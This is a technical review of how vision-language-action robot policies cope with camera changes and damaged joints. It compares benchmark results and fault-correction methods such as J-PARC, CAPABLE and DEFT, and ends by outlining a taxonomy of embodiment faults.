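On a real WidowX arm, π0.5 put a block in a bowl in all ten trials with both cameras working. It succeeded nine times when the scene camera's image was black, five times when that image was frozen, and never when the wrist camera's image was black or frozen. In two of the nine successes with a black scene image, the arm also touched something it shouldn't have.

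Cameras and joints can be roughly compared by what happens when one of them fails completely. With one joint locked, π0.5's success rate ranged from 0 to 87 percent, depending on the joint. In simulation, blacking out the scene camera was worse than locking most joints, but not as bad as locking the shoulder or elbow. The studies used different versions of π0.5, and Suh and colleagues left out the longest tasks, so only the large differences mean much.

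### Camera changes and body faults in one benchmark

LIBERO-RIG allows a closer comparison because Cui and colleagues tested camera changes and body faults on the same tasks and models. The table gives average success rates for the same eight models as before, which averaged 93 percent on the unaltered set-up. The cameras directly record only the first four changes.

| Change | Level 3 | Level 5 | Average of levels 1 to 5 |
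|---|---|---|---|
| Scene camera moved around the workspace | 45 | 31 | 51 |
| Scene camera twisted on its mount | 60 | 31 | 61 |
| Scene camera's field of view changed | 78 | 49 | 74 |
| Wrist camera twisted and shifted | 89 | 43 | 77 |
| Rotated command frame | 75 | 28 | 68 |
| Wrong control rate | 79 | 59 | 63 |
| Commands too strong or too weak | 91 | 74 | 88 |
| Noise in the reported hand pose | 93 | 90 | 92 |

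At level 3, moving the scene camera is clearly the most harmful change, with an average success rate of 44.8 percent. At level 4, the wrong control rate is the most harmful, with 15.3 percent success, because that level runs the controller at 5 Hz. At level 5, rotating the command frame is the most harmful, with 27.9 percent success, but moving the camera gives a rate less than 3 points higher, which is a small gap for a benchmark with only ten tasks per suite.

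The group averages depend largely on which changes the benchmark includes, so they don't settle which group is harder on a policy. The four camera changes average 66 percent across all levels and the four latent ones average 78 percent, which makes camera changes appear worse. But one of the latent changes is noise in the reported hand pose, which affects almost no model. Without it, the latent average falls to 73 percent, and adding a locked shoulder would lower it much further.

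The answer also varies by model. X-VLA averages 97 percent success with a rotated command frame and 30 percent with a moved scene camera. On LIBERO-Object, the mildest camera move, 5 degrees around the workspace, cut its success rate from 97.8 to 37.6 percent. Cosmos Policy shows the opposite pattern, averaging 77 percent with a moved camera and 42 percent with the wrong control rate. A moved camera and a rotated command frame harm π0.5 almost equally, with success rates of 74 and 75 percent.

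Some camera changes may make a task impossible, just as some joint faults do. Cui and colleagues found that in 5 percent of the camera episodes, an object needed for the task was essentially never visible to the altered camera. But hidden objects don't explain the largest drops. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell to 23 percent on LIBERO-Goal at level 4 of the camera moves, although every object it needed was in view.

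### What would make the severities comparable?

Cui and colleagues set the levels separately for each change, so level 3 means 10 degrees for a twisted camera, 20 percent for command strength and 50 Hz for the control rate. If they had halved every camera level, the cameras would have looked less important even if every model responded the same way to any given camera change.

Even when two errors are measured in the same physical unit, which one looks worse can depend on their size. The twisted camera and the rotated command frame share the same five angles, from 2 to 25 degrees. At 10 degrees, the camera error looks worse, with the models averaging 60 percent, compared with 75 percent for the rotated frame. At 25 degrees, the rotated frame looks slightly worse, at 28 percent compared with 31 percent for the camera.

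A degree of camera rotation also causes a different displacement from a degree of command-frame rotation. LIBERO-RIG splits a 2-degree camera twist into about 1.2 degrees each of pitch, yaw and roll. If the scene camera is 1 m from a bowl, the pitch and yaw together shift the bowl's apparent position by nearly 3 cm, close to the 3.5 cm error in the earlier example of a command frame rotated by 10 degrees. The models average about 89 percent with the 2-degree twist and 75 percent with the 10-degree rotation. The body fault therefore looks worse at roughly equal displacement, although the camera twist looked worse at equal angles.

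This calculation is only a rough guide. The hand and the bowl shift together in the twisted camera's image, so a policy that tracks the distance between them would make an error smaller than 3 cm. A better scale would use the measured distance between the hand's final positions in two runs. For a body fault, researchers could run the same chunk of actions on a healthy arm and a faulty one, starting from the same state. For a camera change, they could give the policy the normal and altered images of the same scene and run both resulting chunks on a healthy arm.

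With faults and shifts matched in this way, a test would measure how well a policy recovers from errors of equal size. But a policy that ignores the scene camera would show no displacement for any camera change, so the camera severity would have to differ from model to model. The scale also covers only the first chunk, so it would miss a locked joint that the task needs later. It makes little sense for a changed instruction, because moving the hand elsewhere may be correct.

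A test could also match changes by how often they happen in the field. It could use the camera shift and the calibration error that, say, one robot in twenty reaches after a month of work. Frequency also affects how much each problem lowers average success. A fault that lowers success by 50 points on one day in a hundred lowers the average by 0.5 points, while a camera bump that lowers it by 10 points on one day in ten lowers the average by 1 point. This scale would be the most useful for someone running robots, but it needs maintenance records for small arms and their cameras, which the failure records described earlier don't provide.

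*RobustVLA* uses a third scale, expressing noise as a percentage of the largest value allowed in each kind of input or output. The paper covers 17 disturbances to actions, observations, instructions and the environment. Action noise was the most damaging by this measure. π0's success rate fell to 52.4 percent with noise of 0.05 (2.5 percent of the range) and to zero with noise of 0.1. The researchers attribute this to training only on recordings, which does not teach a policy to recover, so one wrong movement leads to unfamiliar states and further mistakes.

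However, equal percentage changes to pixels and actions aren't equally disruptive. Changing each pixel by 2.5 percent leaves an image easily recognisable, while a similar change in an action can matter when the gripper is closing around the rim of a bowl. The result also looks surprisingly severe next to LIBERO-RIG, where OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 98 percent of episodes with 5 mm of noise inside the controller. If the same 5 cm maximum applied to each command, noise of 0.05 would shift a commanded position by only 2.5 mm. The model, the type of noise or how it enters the system could explain the difference, so action noise may not be the most damaging disturbance for every policy.

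### Does robustness to one kind of change carry over to another?

The clearest evidence comes from OFT-Plus, which Fei and colleagues made by training OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 successful runs from altered LIBERO scenes. The model's LIBERO-Plus score rose from 55.6 to 92.8 percent in the camera category, but only from 21.7 to 30.3 percent in the initial-state category.

Cui and colleagues then tested both models on LIBERO-RIG. OFT-Plus averaged 78.7 percent with the scene camera moved, compared with 59.0 percent for OpenVLA-OFT. The scores were 86.7 and 70.1 percent with the camera twisted, and 92.2 and 87.4 percent with its field of view changed. The models were within 2 points of each other on each of the other eight changes, including all four latent ones.

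One of those eight changes affects the wrist camera. OFT-Plus was trained with altered views from the scene camera but not from the wrist camera, and it scored 72.3 percent with a changed wrist camera, slightly below OpenVLA-OFT's 73.0 percent. Robustness to changes in the scene camera's view therefore didn't carry over even to the other camera. This makes the lack of improvement on body faults less surprising and suggests that the training helped only with the changes it included.

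In a smaller experiment that supports the same conclusion, Cui and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT on demonstrations replayed with altered cameras. The resulting model did better with changed cameras on the short tasks it had practised, but no better with latent faults. Its success rate on the unaltered LIBERO-10 suite fell to 69 percent. A different mix of training data brought this back up to 85 percent but lost most of the camera gains.

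Cleaning up the images doesn't help with disturbances beyond vision. *RobustVLA* tests BYOVLA, a method that finds and repaints distracting parts of an image before the policy receives it. BYOVLA improved success by 22.3 points when the camera had dead pixels and by 4.0 points on average across the visual disturbances. It made no measurable difference to success when the actions or instructions were disturbed.

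Training on noisy actions might seem more relevant to a faulty body. *RobustVLA* also introduces a training method of the same name. It repeatedly finds the small change to the recorded actions that most increases the policy's error, then trains the policy to handle that change. It also trains the policy to give the same actions when images or instructions change in ways that don't affect the task. On π0, the method improved average success across the 17 disturbances by 12.6 points over the methods it was compared with.

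Jo and colleagues applied the method to π0.5, using its published code, and tested the resulting policy with faulty joints. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the seven joints.

| Condition | π0.5 | π0.5 with RobustVLA training |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy arm | 96.6 | 96.2 |
| 5% of normal range | 61.3 | 60.3 |
| 3% of normal range | 56.6 | 56.0 |
| Locked | 48.4 | 47.5 |
| Friction ×150 | 61.4 | 59.4 |
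| Friction ×200 | 57.7 | 56.5 |
| Friction ×300 | 55.1 | 52.9 |

The training didn't help under any of the faults. It may have done slight harm, but the differences are small enough that another training run could reverse some of them.

One possible explanation is that the method alters the recorded actions but keeps the original images, so the network never receives an image of the arm after a wrong movement. A locked joint produces many such images, and the policy has to choose a useful action for each. Jo and colleagues found that locked joints and action noise lead to different patterns of movement, so even a policy that had learned to recover from random noise might not cope with a locked joint.

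These results cover OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, two training methods and one simulated arm. The particular kinds of training tested failed to carry over, but a broader mix might do better, for example one that includes images recorded after the arm had strayed from its path. Real hardware problems can also occur together, as when a collision moves a camera and bends a link. Fei and colleagues found that pairs of perceptual and initial-state changes typically reduced success by more than their separate effects would predict. For example, if two changes each halve the success rate, independent effects would leave a quarter of it. LIBERO-RIG alters only one property of the robot at a time, so it can't be used to test whether camera changes and body faults combine in the same way.

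Transfer in the other direction, from body faults to perceptual shifts, remains an open question because none of the experiments described so far trained a policy on faulty bodies and then tested it with moved cameras or changed instructions. ΔWAM's results are an indirect reason to try it. During training, a separate model predicts how the video would change if the robot acted slightly differently, and ΔWAM learns to predict the affected parts more accurately. With this extra training, its reported average on LIBERO-Plus rose from 79.0 to 87.8 percent. Learning how actions affect the scene may therefore help with some perceptual shifts, but the predictions were all for a healthy robot, and the tests included no body faults.

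## Can a policy work around a damaged body?

A policy can work around a damaged body to some extent. In recent experiments, policies with an added correction method complete many episodes that they otherwise fail, usually with little loss of performance on a healthy arm. How much a method recovers depends mainly on which joint has failed, and results conflict on whether any method helps with a locked shoulder or elbow. Some methods need a description of the fault, while others infer it from the arm's recent movements.

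### Telling the controller which joint has locked

Jo and colleagues used constrained inverse kinematics in the controller to which they gave the identity of the locked joint. This method leaves the policy unchanged and alters only how its output is converted into joint angles. The controller slightly lowered π0.5's average, and OpenVLA-OFT also did worse with it, falling from 42.3 to 39.4 percent. For π0.5, it helped only with a locked hand joint, by 2 points. It did the most harm with a locked wrist, which π0.5 tolerates well without it.

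On the flat two-joint arm used earlier, good corrections at each step can add up to a bad path. The elbow locks with the hand at (0.3, 0.3), and the policy outputs a chunk of eight deltas, each 2 cm in −x. For each delta, the controller turns the shoulder by the amount that leaves the hand closest to its target. By the end of the chunk, the hand has moved about 10 cm in −x and 7.5 cm in +y, instead of 16 cm in −x. Each delta starts from the hand's measured position, so the controller never corrects the sideways error from the previous step.

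The Panda's six remaining joints would usually leave much smaller errors than this. But even when they put the hand in the right place, the rest of the arm is in a different position. This may bring another joint close to its limit a few steps later, and the arm may look unlike anything in the policy's training images. Jo and colleagues point out that the controller can't prevent this, because it has no record of the path so far and no information about the path the policy learned.

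A similar method did better in tests in *CAPABLE* (Khoshnazar, Dehghani Tezerjani and colleagues, 2026). The controller compared recent commands with movements to estimate how well each joint was responding, then shifted motion towards the responsive joints. On 28 LIBERO tasks, it raised OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 41.6 to 61.3 percent across four locked joints, and from 24.8 to 32.9 percent with the upper-arm joint locked. But on a healthy arm it lowered success from 91.4 to 81.6 percent, perhaps because it sometimes mistook a healthy joint for a faulty one.

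These averages aren't comparable with Jo and colleagues' because, for the four joints, Khoshnazar and colleagues counted only tasks in which the policy sometimes succeeded with the joint locked and had room to improve. Still, their result suggests that correcting each step separately can help, and that the failure of constrained inverse kinematics may be partly specific to the controller Jo and colleagues used.

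### Telling the policy how healthy each joint is

Arslan and Erkent give the fault description to the policy instead of the controller. The description is a health vector h with seven numbers, one per joint, ranging from 1 for a healthy joint to 0 for a locked one. A health of 0.7 is the same as a weakness of 0.3.

A small network, the health projector, converts h into a vector of the size VLA-Adapter uses internally:

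f = W<sub>2</sub> · GELU(W<sub>1</sub>h + b<sub>1</sub>) + b<sub>2</sub>

GELU is a smooth non-linear function, and training sets the weights W and b. The model adds f to the vector that represents the arm's reported state. W<sub>2</sub> and b<sub>2</sub> start at zero, so f is zero at first and the model begins training with its original behaviour. Arslan and Erkent trained only the projector and a small set of existing inputs to the action network, about 900,000 parameters together.

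The training data consisted of 178 episodes. In 50 of them, the original model controlled a healthy arm. In the other 128, the arm had a weakened joint, and Arslan and Erkent steered it with a mouse and keyboard in the conditions where the original model failed.

The table averages the success rates over the four weakness levels, in percent.

| Weakened joint | Original model | With health vector |
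|---|---|---|
| Base | 99.4 | 80.0 |
| Shoulder | 15.0 | 28.3 |
| Upper arm | 88.1 | 89.5 |
| Elbow | 10.6 | 19.0 |
| Forearm | 97.5 | 92.8 |
| Wrist | 81.9 | 84.3 |
| Hand | 90.0 | 77.5 |
| All seven | 68.9 | 67.3 |

The largest gain was at the shoulder, where success at a weakness of 0.3 rose from 45 to 89 percent. Success on a healthy arm did not fall, at 99.0 percent compared with 97.5 percent for the original model. But the new model did worse with faults that the original had tolerated, particularly in the base and hand joints. These losses offset the gains, leaving an overall drop of 1.6 points, which is small enough to be chance.

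Arslan and Erkent attribute the losses to training data with few examples of faults that the original model already handled. The hand joint's scores support this explanation, rising from 71 percent at a weakness of 0.3 to 82 percent at 0.9, even though the arm can do less at 0.9. The model therefore seems to have learned what to do for particular values of the vector rather than a general rule for how weakness limits movement.

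If a robot's fault is known, switching between the two models could avoid some of the losses. Choosing the better model for each of the 28 combinations of joint and weakness would give an average of about 74 percent. That figure is somewhat optimistic because it uses the same episodes to choose the better model and to calculate the average.

The experiment also has no comparison model trained on the same 178 episodes without the health vector, so some of the improvement could come from practice with weak joints. A real robot would need another system to measure each joint's health, since the simulator supplied the exact values here.

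### Planning within the joints' remaining limits

*Moving On, Even When You're Broken* (Briscoe-Martinez, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) calls a robot fail-active if it keeps working despite a fault, possibly with reduced abilities. The paper's system, DEFT, plans a whole movement at once, taking the damaged joints' limits into account.

DEFT is a diffusion model, a network that starts from random noise and removes it in steps, here to generate a path for the arm. For each joint, it receives the lowest and highest angle and the lowest and highest speed that the joint can still reach. It also receives the arm's starting and final joint angles and a label for the type of movement. The movement can be free or can keep the hand level and on a straight line, as in pushing a drawer shut. At each of 25 steps, DEFT resets the two ends of the path to their required values, forces every angle and speed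 in between to stay within the joints' remaining limits, and predicts a less noisy path.

Briscoe-Martinez and colleagues created their training data by using conventional planners to compute paths for a healthy arm. They then assigned each path a set of reduced limits that it already satisfied, so they didn't have to plan for a damaged arm.

The simulated tests covered about 4,700 failure conditions, each affecting one to seven joints of a Panda arm. DEFT's paths met all the requirements 74.5 percent of the time, compared with 36.9 percent for conventional planners. The rates were 99.6 and 42.4 percent for free movements, and 46.4 and 30.9 percent for straight-line movements. Some of the straight-line problems may have had no solution, because the researchers checked only the two ends of each path.

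Describing the fault to the network seems to have helped little in simulation. A version without that input scored within 1 or 2 points of the full version, so most of the improvement probably came from forcing the path into the limits.

The difference was larger on a real arm, with ten runs per method. In one task, an arm with a reduced range in every joint had to open a drawer, push an object to where it could grasp it, put it inside and close the drawer. DEFT succeeded ten times, the version without a fault description six times, and the conventional planner never. In the other task, an arm with a locked elbow had to pick up an eraser and wipe a whiteboard. The average scores, with partial credit, were 1.00 for DEFT, 0.93 for the version without a fault description and 0.35 for the planner. However, the version without a fault description also lacked the step that fixes the two ends of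 the path, so its drops and missed grasps may not all come from the missing description.

DEFT is not a VLA model. It takes no images or instructions, and something else has to supply the goal and the order of the movements. In the drawer task, for example, the researchers had made a push one of the five stages. Pushing is useful because a damaged arm may be unable to grasp an object where it lies but able to push it somewhere better. DEFT didn't find this plan itself, and a method that only adjusts a policy's commands is unlikely to find such a plan either.

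### Inferring the fault from recent movement

J-PARC, a correction module by Jo and colleagues, adjusts the commands of a frozen policy, meaning one whose weights no longer change. It needs no description of the fault while the robot is working.

First, a small recurrent network takes as input how far each joint moved in each of the last six steps, which together last 0.3 seconds at LIBERO's usual rate. It condenses these movements into 128 numbers. Jo and colleagues trained this network beforehand to identify whether the arm had a fault and, if so, in which joint.

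A second network, the calibrator, receives those numbers along with the arm's current state, the policy's next eight actions, and a record of recent commands and corrections. For each action, it outputs three numbers that shift the hand's commanded movement in x, y and z. It leaves the rotation and gripper commands unchanged, because correcting the hand's orientation could make the arm change configuration unnecessarily.

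To train the calibrator, Jo and colleagues ran the policy from the same starting state on a healthy arm and on one with a locked joint. The healthy run provides a reference position x<sup>ref</sup> for the hand at every step. In the faulty run, they measured how far the hand's position x<sub>i</sub> was from the next reference position. If the distance was 2 cm or less, the calibrator's target was to change nothing. If it was more, the target was a command towards the reference:

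a\* = α · (x<sup>ref</sup><sub>i+1</sub> − x<sub>i</sub>), with α = |a| / |x<sup>ref</sup><sub>i+1</sub> − x<sup>ref</sup><sub>i</sub>|

Here a is the policy's own translation command, and α converts a distance into a command of suitable strength. If a has size 0.2 and the healthy hand advances 1 cm in this step, a hand 3 cm from its next reference position gets a command of size 0.6, pointing straight at that position. The calibrator learns to output the difference between a\* and a.

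Each step has its own reference position, so a hand that is on the right path but more than 2 cm behind that position also gets a correction. This could help with faults that mainly slow the arm down.

The table gives π0.5's success rates with and without J-PARC, in percent.

| Joint | Locked, π0.5 | Locked, with J-PARC | Friction ×300, π0.5 | Friction ×300, with J-PARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 57.4 | 72.2 | 60.5 | 69.2 |
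| Shoulder | 0 | 0 | 34.0 | 32.2 |
| Upper arm | 37.5 | 56.1 | 44.0 | 55.6 |
| Elbow | 5.1 | 5.4 | 5.9 | 6.6 |
| Forearm | 85.2 | 87.6 | 84.3 | 86.0 |
| Wrist | 86.9 | 91.2 | 89.0 | 92.5 |
| Hand | 66.7 | 73.8 | 67.7 | 72.3 |
| Average | 48.4 | 55.2 | 55.1 | 59.2 |

On a healthy arm, success was about the same with J-PARC (97.0 percent) as without it (96.6 percent). With locked joints, J-PARC recovered on average about a seventh of the success lost to the fault, and 70 percent of that gain came from the base and upper-arm joints. Success with OpenVLA-OFT rose less, from 42.3 to 46.8 percent.

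Jo and colleagues trained J-PARC only on locked joints, so they count its gains under friction as transfer to a new kind of fault. Those gains are weak evidence of transfer for the forearm, wrist, hand and elbow, because the extra friction may have nearly locked those joints. The upper-arm joint provides better evidence. At 150 times its normal friction, it moved enough for π0.5 to succeed 9 percentage points more often than with the joint locked, and J-PARC still raised success from 46.6 to 63.0 percent.

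J-PARC showed little sign of transferring to a joint it wasn't trained on. Jo and colleagues left the shoulder and elbow out of the training data because locking them often made the task nearly impossible. π0.5 still completed many tasks with friction in the shoulder, so improvement was possible, but J-PARC changed the success rate by no more than 2.2 points at any friction level.

Identifying the faulty joint seems to have mattered less than expected in an ablation, a test in which researchers remove parts of a system to measure what each contributes. Over the five joints used in training, π0.5 averaged 66.7 percent with a locked joint. A calibrator with neither the encoder nor the record of recent steps averaged 71.1 percent. Adding the encoder raised this to 72.3 percent, and then adding the record as well raised it to 76.2 percent. The record of commands and positions may already contain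 most of the evidence of the fault. A version with the record but no encoder would test this.

J-PARC's main practical limitation is that each starting state in its training data needs a healthy reference run of the same task. Each of the four LIBERO suites also needed its own calibrator. On the real WidowX arm, Jo and colleagues again recorded healthy runs of the bowl task first. J-PARC succeeded in most trials with a locked joint, but they report no exact counts. They tested only joints 4 and 5, because locking the others made the task nearly impossible or risked damaging the arm.

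### Learning corrections by trial and error

CAPABLE, Khoshnazar and colleagues' own method, needs neither reference runs nor fault labels. It also adds a correction to the commands of a frozen policy (OpenVLA-OFT), but it learns the correction by reinforcement learning. It tries different corrections in simulation and is rewarded only when the task succeeds. Each training run lasted 1.4 million steps, equivalent to about 19 hours of arm movement at LIBERO's usual rate.

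CAPABLE keeps a record of the last 16 steps for each of the arm's seven joints. Each record includes the joint's angle, speed and movement, the commands to the arm, the hand's movement, and the joint's column in the Jacobian, which shows how turning that joint would move the hand. One small network processes every record with the same weights. Its input doesn't identify the joint, so a pattern such as "the arm received a command but this joint barely moved" can mean the same thing for every joint. Another network combines the seven results into an estimate of what the arm can still do.

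To make this estimate reflect the physics, CAPABLE also learns to predict how far each joint and the hand will actually move. The simulator can check these predictions without anyone labelling the fault. The final correction is at most a tenth of the full command in each of the six directions of movement and rotation.

Khoshnazar and colleagues trained CAPABLE with the base, forearm, wrist or hand joint locked and held out upper-arm faults for testing. They chose the 28 tasks without using any upper-arm results. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs for the learned methods.

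| Method | Healthy arm | Joints locked in training | Upper arm locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT alone | 91.4 | 41.6 | 24.8 |
| Shifting motion to responsive joints | 81.6 | 61.3 | 32.9 |
| One network reading all joints together | 88.1 | 73.8 | 41.9 |
| DEFT | 89.7 | 70.1 | 62.8 |
| CAPABLE | 90.8 | 86.7 | 59.3 |

CAPABLE recovered about half of the success lost to the upper-arm fault, although it had never trained on a fault in that joint. The method in the third row, which had the same parameter count and training but processed all the joints' records together, did 17 points worse. This suggests that processing each joint's record with the same network helps CAPABLE transfer to a new joint. DEFT did slightly better with the upper arm locked, but it received the true condition of every joint and a goal calculated from the objects' exact positions, which a real robot would have to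 estimate.

Recent history was again important. Without it, CAPABLE's success rate with the upper arm locked fell from 59.3 to 39.4 percent.

Without further training, CAPABLE also helped with other upper-arm faults, though less consistently. For joints with friction, it raised success from 40.6 to 64.2 percent, averaged over friction torques of 1, 3 and 5 N·m. For joints with a reduced range, it raised success from 32.7 to 48.2 percent, but the network that read all the joints together reached 54.7 percent. Khoshnazar and colleagues suggest that a joint with friction responds much like a locked one, because it moves too little on every command. A joint with a reduced range responds normally until it reaches its limit, so its recent history may contain no sign of the fault.

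CAPABLE's results for the shoulder and elbow contradict those of Jo and colleagues. In a separate test on eight tasks, Khoshnazar and colleagues left out one joint at a time during training and then locked it. CAPABLE succeeded in 56.2 percent of episodes with a locked shoulder and 63.6 percent with a locked elbow. In Jo and colleagues' tests, every method scored 0 with a locked shoulder, over 2,000 episodes each, and no method scored above 6 percent with a locked elbow.

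One explanation is that the eight tasks were easier, and another is that the two simulations lock a joint differently. Khoshnazar and colleagues lock it with a constraint in the physics engine, which may let the joint move slightly, so they monitor it for drift. They don't report the unaided policy's scores on these eight tasks, so it is unclear how much CAPABLE added. They also left J-PARC out of their comparison because it had no public code or peer-reviewed results. Running both methods on the same tasks with the same lock would show whether a locked shoulder is a physical limit.

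CAPABLE also ran on a real Panda arm, after training only in a simulated copy of the workspace. It succeeded in 24 of 30 trials with a locked joint, compared with 13 of 30 for the network that read all the joints together. With the upper arm locked, CAPABLE succeeded in 7 of 10 trials and the other network in 4 of 10. The trials didn't include the original policy without a correction, so they don't show how much either method improved on it.

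### Relearning, and robots that adapt their walk

Engineers traditionally protect a machine against faults by duplicating its critical parts. *Enhancing Hardware Fault Tolerance in Machines with Reinforcement Learning Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Schoepp, Taghian and colleagues, 2024) reviews the alternative of adapting the software. In a well-known example, Cully and colleagues (2015) used a simulator to build a map of many possible behaviours and how well each should work. When the real robot was damaged, it tried the most promising behaviour, updated the map with the result, and repeated this until one worked well enough. The search took minutes, but only when a few numbers could describe the behaviour.

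Schoepp and colleagues studied a slower approach, in which the robot continues reinforcement learning after the fault. With one algorithm, a simulated four-legged robot with a restricted ankle needed the equivalent of 1.2 days of movement to reach a level of performance that took a second algorithm 10.1 days. A simulated arm needed only minutes, but it only had to move its hand to a point in space. When its shoulder sensor was stuck at a fixed reading, the arm relearned fastest if it discarded everything it had learned before. A real arm could do a lot of damage in a day of trial and error, so methods such as CAPABLE do the learning in simulation, before any fault occurs.

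Researchers applied this idea early to legged robots. *Saving the Limping* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) trained a controller on a simulated four-legged robot in which a random joint locked at a random moment. A teacher network received the robot's true state, including which joint had failed. A student network learned to infer the same information from one second of sensor readings, and at the end of training the controller received only the student's output. On a real Unitree A1 with a locked joint, this controller stayed upright for the full 20 seconds in every test. A controller trained without faults lasted 5 percent of that time on average when a calf joint was locked in software, and the manufacturer's controller failed immediately when the joint was locked mechanically. The advantage was smaller on rough simulated ground, where the new controller lasted 56.5 percent of the time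 on average, compared with 44.7 percent for the one trained without faults.

In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) extended this approach to many bodies and a much longer memory. They trained one network on about 100,000 computer-generated robots with two or four legs and sometimes wheels. Its memory covers up to 18 seconds and can include earlier falls. When they locked one knee of a real four-legged robot, the robot first tipped forwards, then shifted its weight onto the other three legs and was walking within 2 to 3 seconds. After they cut off its lower legs, it learned to walk on the stumps. The training included neither kind of damage.

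LocoFormer's tests cover only walking and rolling. Its developers expect the same recipe to work for other skills that a simulator can generate in large quantities, but they haven't tried it on an arm handling objects. The corrections for arms described above use much shorter histories than LocoFormer does, 0.3 seconds for J-PARC and 0.8 seconds for CAPABLE. A longer memory might help most when a joint's range is restricted, because the robot could remember where the joint stopped a few seconds ago.

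It may also be harder for a robot arm to learn from failures the way a walking robot learns from falls. A walking robot that falls can often get up and try again in much the same situation, but an arm that knocks over a full glass faces a different task on its second attempt.

### When should the robot stop instead?

Industrial robots normally halt when they detect a fault, and Briscoe-Martinez and colleagues report that prevailing safety standards require it. Stopping is a serious problem when the robot is hard to reach, and they give two examples from Mars. The shoulder joint on the rover Opportunity's arm first stalled in November 2005, and engineers kept the arm in use for years by adjusting the voltage and changing how the rover stowed the arm. The rover Curiosity took no drilled samples for about 18 months, until engineers had designed a new way to drill. In both cases, the engineers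 had plenty of time to work out a safe change.

For a robot that has to decide by itself, the choice depends on three quantities. Let p be the chance that it finishes the task with its damaged body, B the benefit of finishing compared with stopping, and C the extra cost of a failed attempt compared with stopping. Continuing is worthwhile if pB > (1 − p)C, which means

p > C / (B + C)

If a failure would be as bad as a success would be good, as might be true of moving a plastic bowl across an empty table, the robot should continue when p, its chance of success, is above 50 percent. CAPABLE's 59.3 percent success rate with a locked upper arm would be enough. If a failure would be 20 times as bad as a success would be good, for example because the arm is carrying hot soup near a person, p has to be above 95 percent. None of the correction methods comes close to that with a locked upper arm.

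The average success rate in a benchmark is a poor estimate of p, because success varies widely with the task and the joint. The robot needs an estimate for its present fault and task, which J-PARC and CAPABLE don't provide. They output a correction even when the task has become impossible. During training, CAPABLE uses a network that estimates future reward, but discards it before deployment. Keeping this network might help a robot decide when to give up, if the estimates proved reliable under unfamiliar faults.

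Success rates also leave out harm done during the task. A corrected arm may complete the task after hitting something, or fail more forcefully than an uncorrected one. In the simulated walking robot with a locked joint, Liu, Zhang and colleagues found that the controller applied a large torque whenever it commanded an angle the joint couldn't reach. In a real robot, that torque could permanently damage a joint that was only temporarily jammed.

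A robot has to detect a fault before it can stop or compensate, and it has little time to do so. At a hand speed of 250 mm/s, the arm travels 7.5 cm in the 0.3 seconds of movement that J-PARC's encoder reads, and 20 cm in the 0.8 seconds that CAPABLE reads. False alarms limit how sensitive the detector can be. A detector that checks the arm 20 times a second makes 576,000 checks in an eight-hour shift. To cause no more than one unnecessary stop per shift, it must raise a false alarm in fewer than two checks in a million. Jo and colleagues plot their encoder's outputs and show that they form separate clusters for different faulty joints, but the plot doesn't give a rate of false alarms or missed faults.

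The detector must also distinguish a fault from ordinary contact. A joint that barely moves when commanded may have locked, or the hand may be pushing against a closed drawer. A sensible response is to slow down, move the hand away from any objects, and test one joint at a time with a small movement. Testing a joint this way would take a few seconds and give much clearer evidence than its movements during a task. But if a joint is swinging freely, any test movement could make the arm fall, so the robot should apply its brakes immediately.

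A robot also needs to distinguish damage from deliberate limits on its movement. J-PARC could treat a deliberately restricted joint as damaged and use the other joints to steer the hand back towards its usual path. If the restriction was meant to keep the arm away from a person, this correction could defeat that purpose. The low-level controller imposes such limits and can report them, so the correction module should receive those reports and not compensate for deliberate limits.

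Built-in protection can also stop the arm before a correction takes effect. In tests on the real Panda, Khoshnazar and colleagues locked a joint by commanding it to hold its angle, because mechanically blocking it could have triggered the arm's safety reflex. Their 24 successes therefore show that CAPABLE can work around a joint that holds still on command, but an arm with a jammed gearbox might shut itself down before CAPABLE could compensate.

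## What should a taxonomy of embodiment faults contain?

A taxonomy of embodiment faults should describe each fault by several separate properties, because a single name leaves out too much. A single cause, such as a collision, can bend a link, shift an encoder and loosen the gripper at once. Faults with the same effect can also have different causes that call for different responses. For example, a seized bearing, a closed brake and a safety setting can all keep a joint still.

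A full entry would record the fault's cause, where it acts between command and motion, which parameter it alters, the size of the change in physical units, what evidence of it is available to the policy, when it starts and how long it lasts, whether the task is still possible, whether anything informs the system of the fault, and what harm follows if the policy continues. This scheme combines existing lists and experiments and is not an established standard.

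### What the existing lists leave out

Roboticists classified faults long before VLA models existed. Visinsky, Cavallaro and Walker published a survey of fault detection and fault tolerance in 1994. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Carlson, Murphy and Nelson (2004) separated physical failures from human-caused ones, such as design flaws and user mistakes. They also recorded whether a team could repair the robot in the field and whether the failure ended its mission. Such categories help an operator plan for spares and repairs, but they are little use for predicting how a policy will perform, because a "control fault" could mean anything from a late command to a dead motor.

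FailBench, by Nguyen and colleagues, has the longest of the recent lists, with 19 failure types: seven for actuators, six for sensors, three for the gripper or other tool, and three for the power supply. Each type has an onset, a duration and one of four severity levels, from minor to critical. The software already supports types such as a complete shutdown, a loose joint, a noisy sensor, a drifting sensor and a gripper failure, and Nguyen and colleagues plan to add more. The paper's experiment covers only dropped objects and uses a conventional path planner, so it provides no evidence about VLA models.

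Some of FailBench's types combine faults that would affect a policy differently. "Complete shutdown" covers both a failed motor driver and an emergency stop, but on an arm with brakes, a failed driver may leave a joint swinging, while an emergency stop holds it still. FailBench lists control delay under sensor failures, although a late command changes the arm's motion even when every sensor is accurate. Each type also has a fixed onset. For example, friction always develops gradually, so the list has no entry for a joint that a collision suddenly stiffens. The four degrees of severity have no physical units, which makes it hard to match "severe" friction to a measurement on a real arm.

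LIBERO-RIG uses physical units, but its eleven changes leave out friction, backlash and locked joints, and each lasts for the whole episode. Jo and colleagues cover locked joints, restricted ranges and friction, but they give friction only as a multiple of an unstated value. The simulation they used also had a setting for maximum motor torque, so they could have tested a weakened motor by changing one more number.

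### Why the altered parameter needs its own entry

Two studies can use the same label for different faults. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) gives each joint a health between 0 and 1 and multiplies the joint's command by that number. Arslan and Erkent use the same scale, but in their simulation a lower health reduces both the motor's gain and the joint's range. At a health of 0, a torque-controlled joint would swing freely in the first study because it receives no torque, but it is locked in the second. A taxonomy entry that records the physical change, such as "maximum torque 56 N·m instead of 80 N·m", avoids this confusion.

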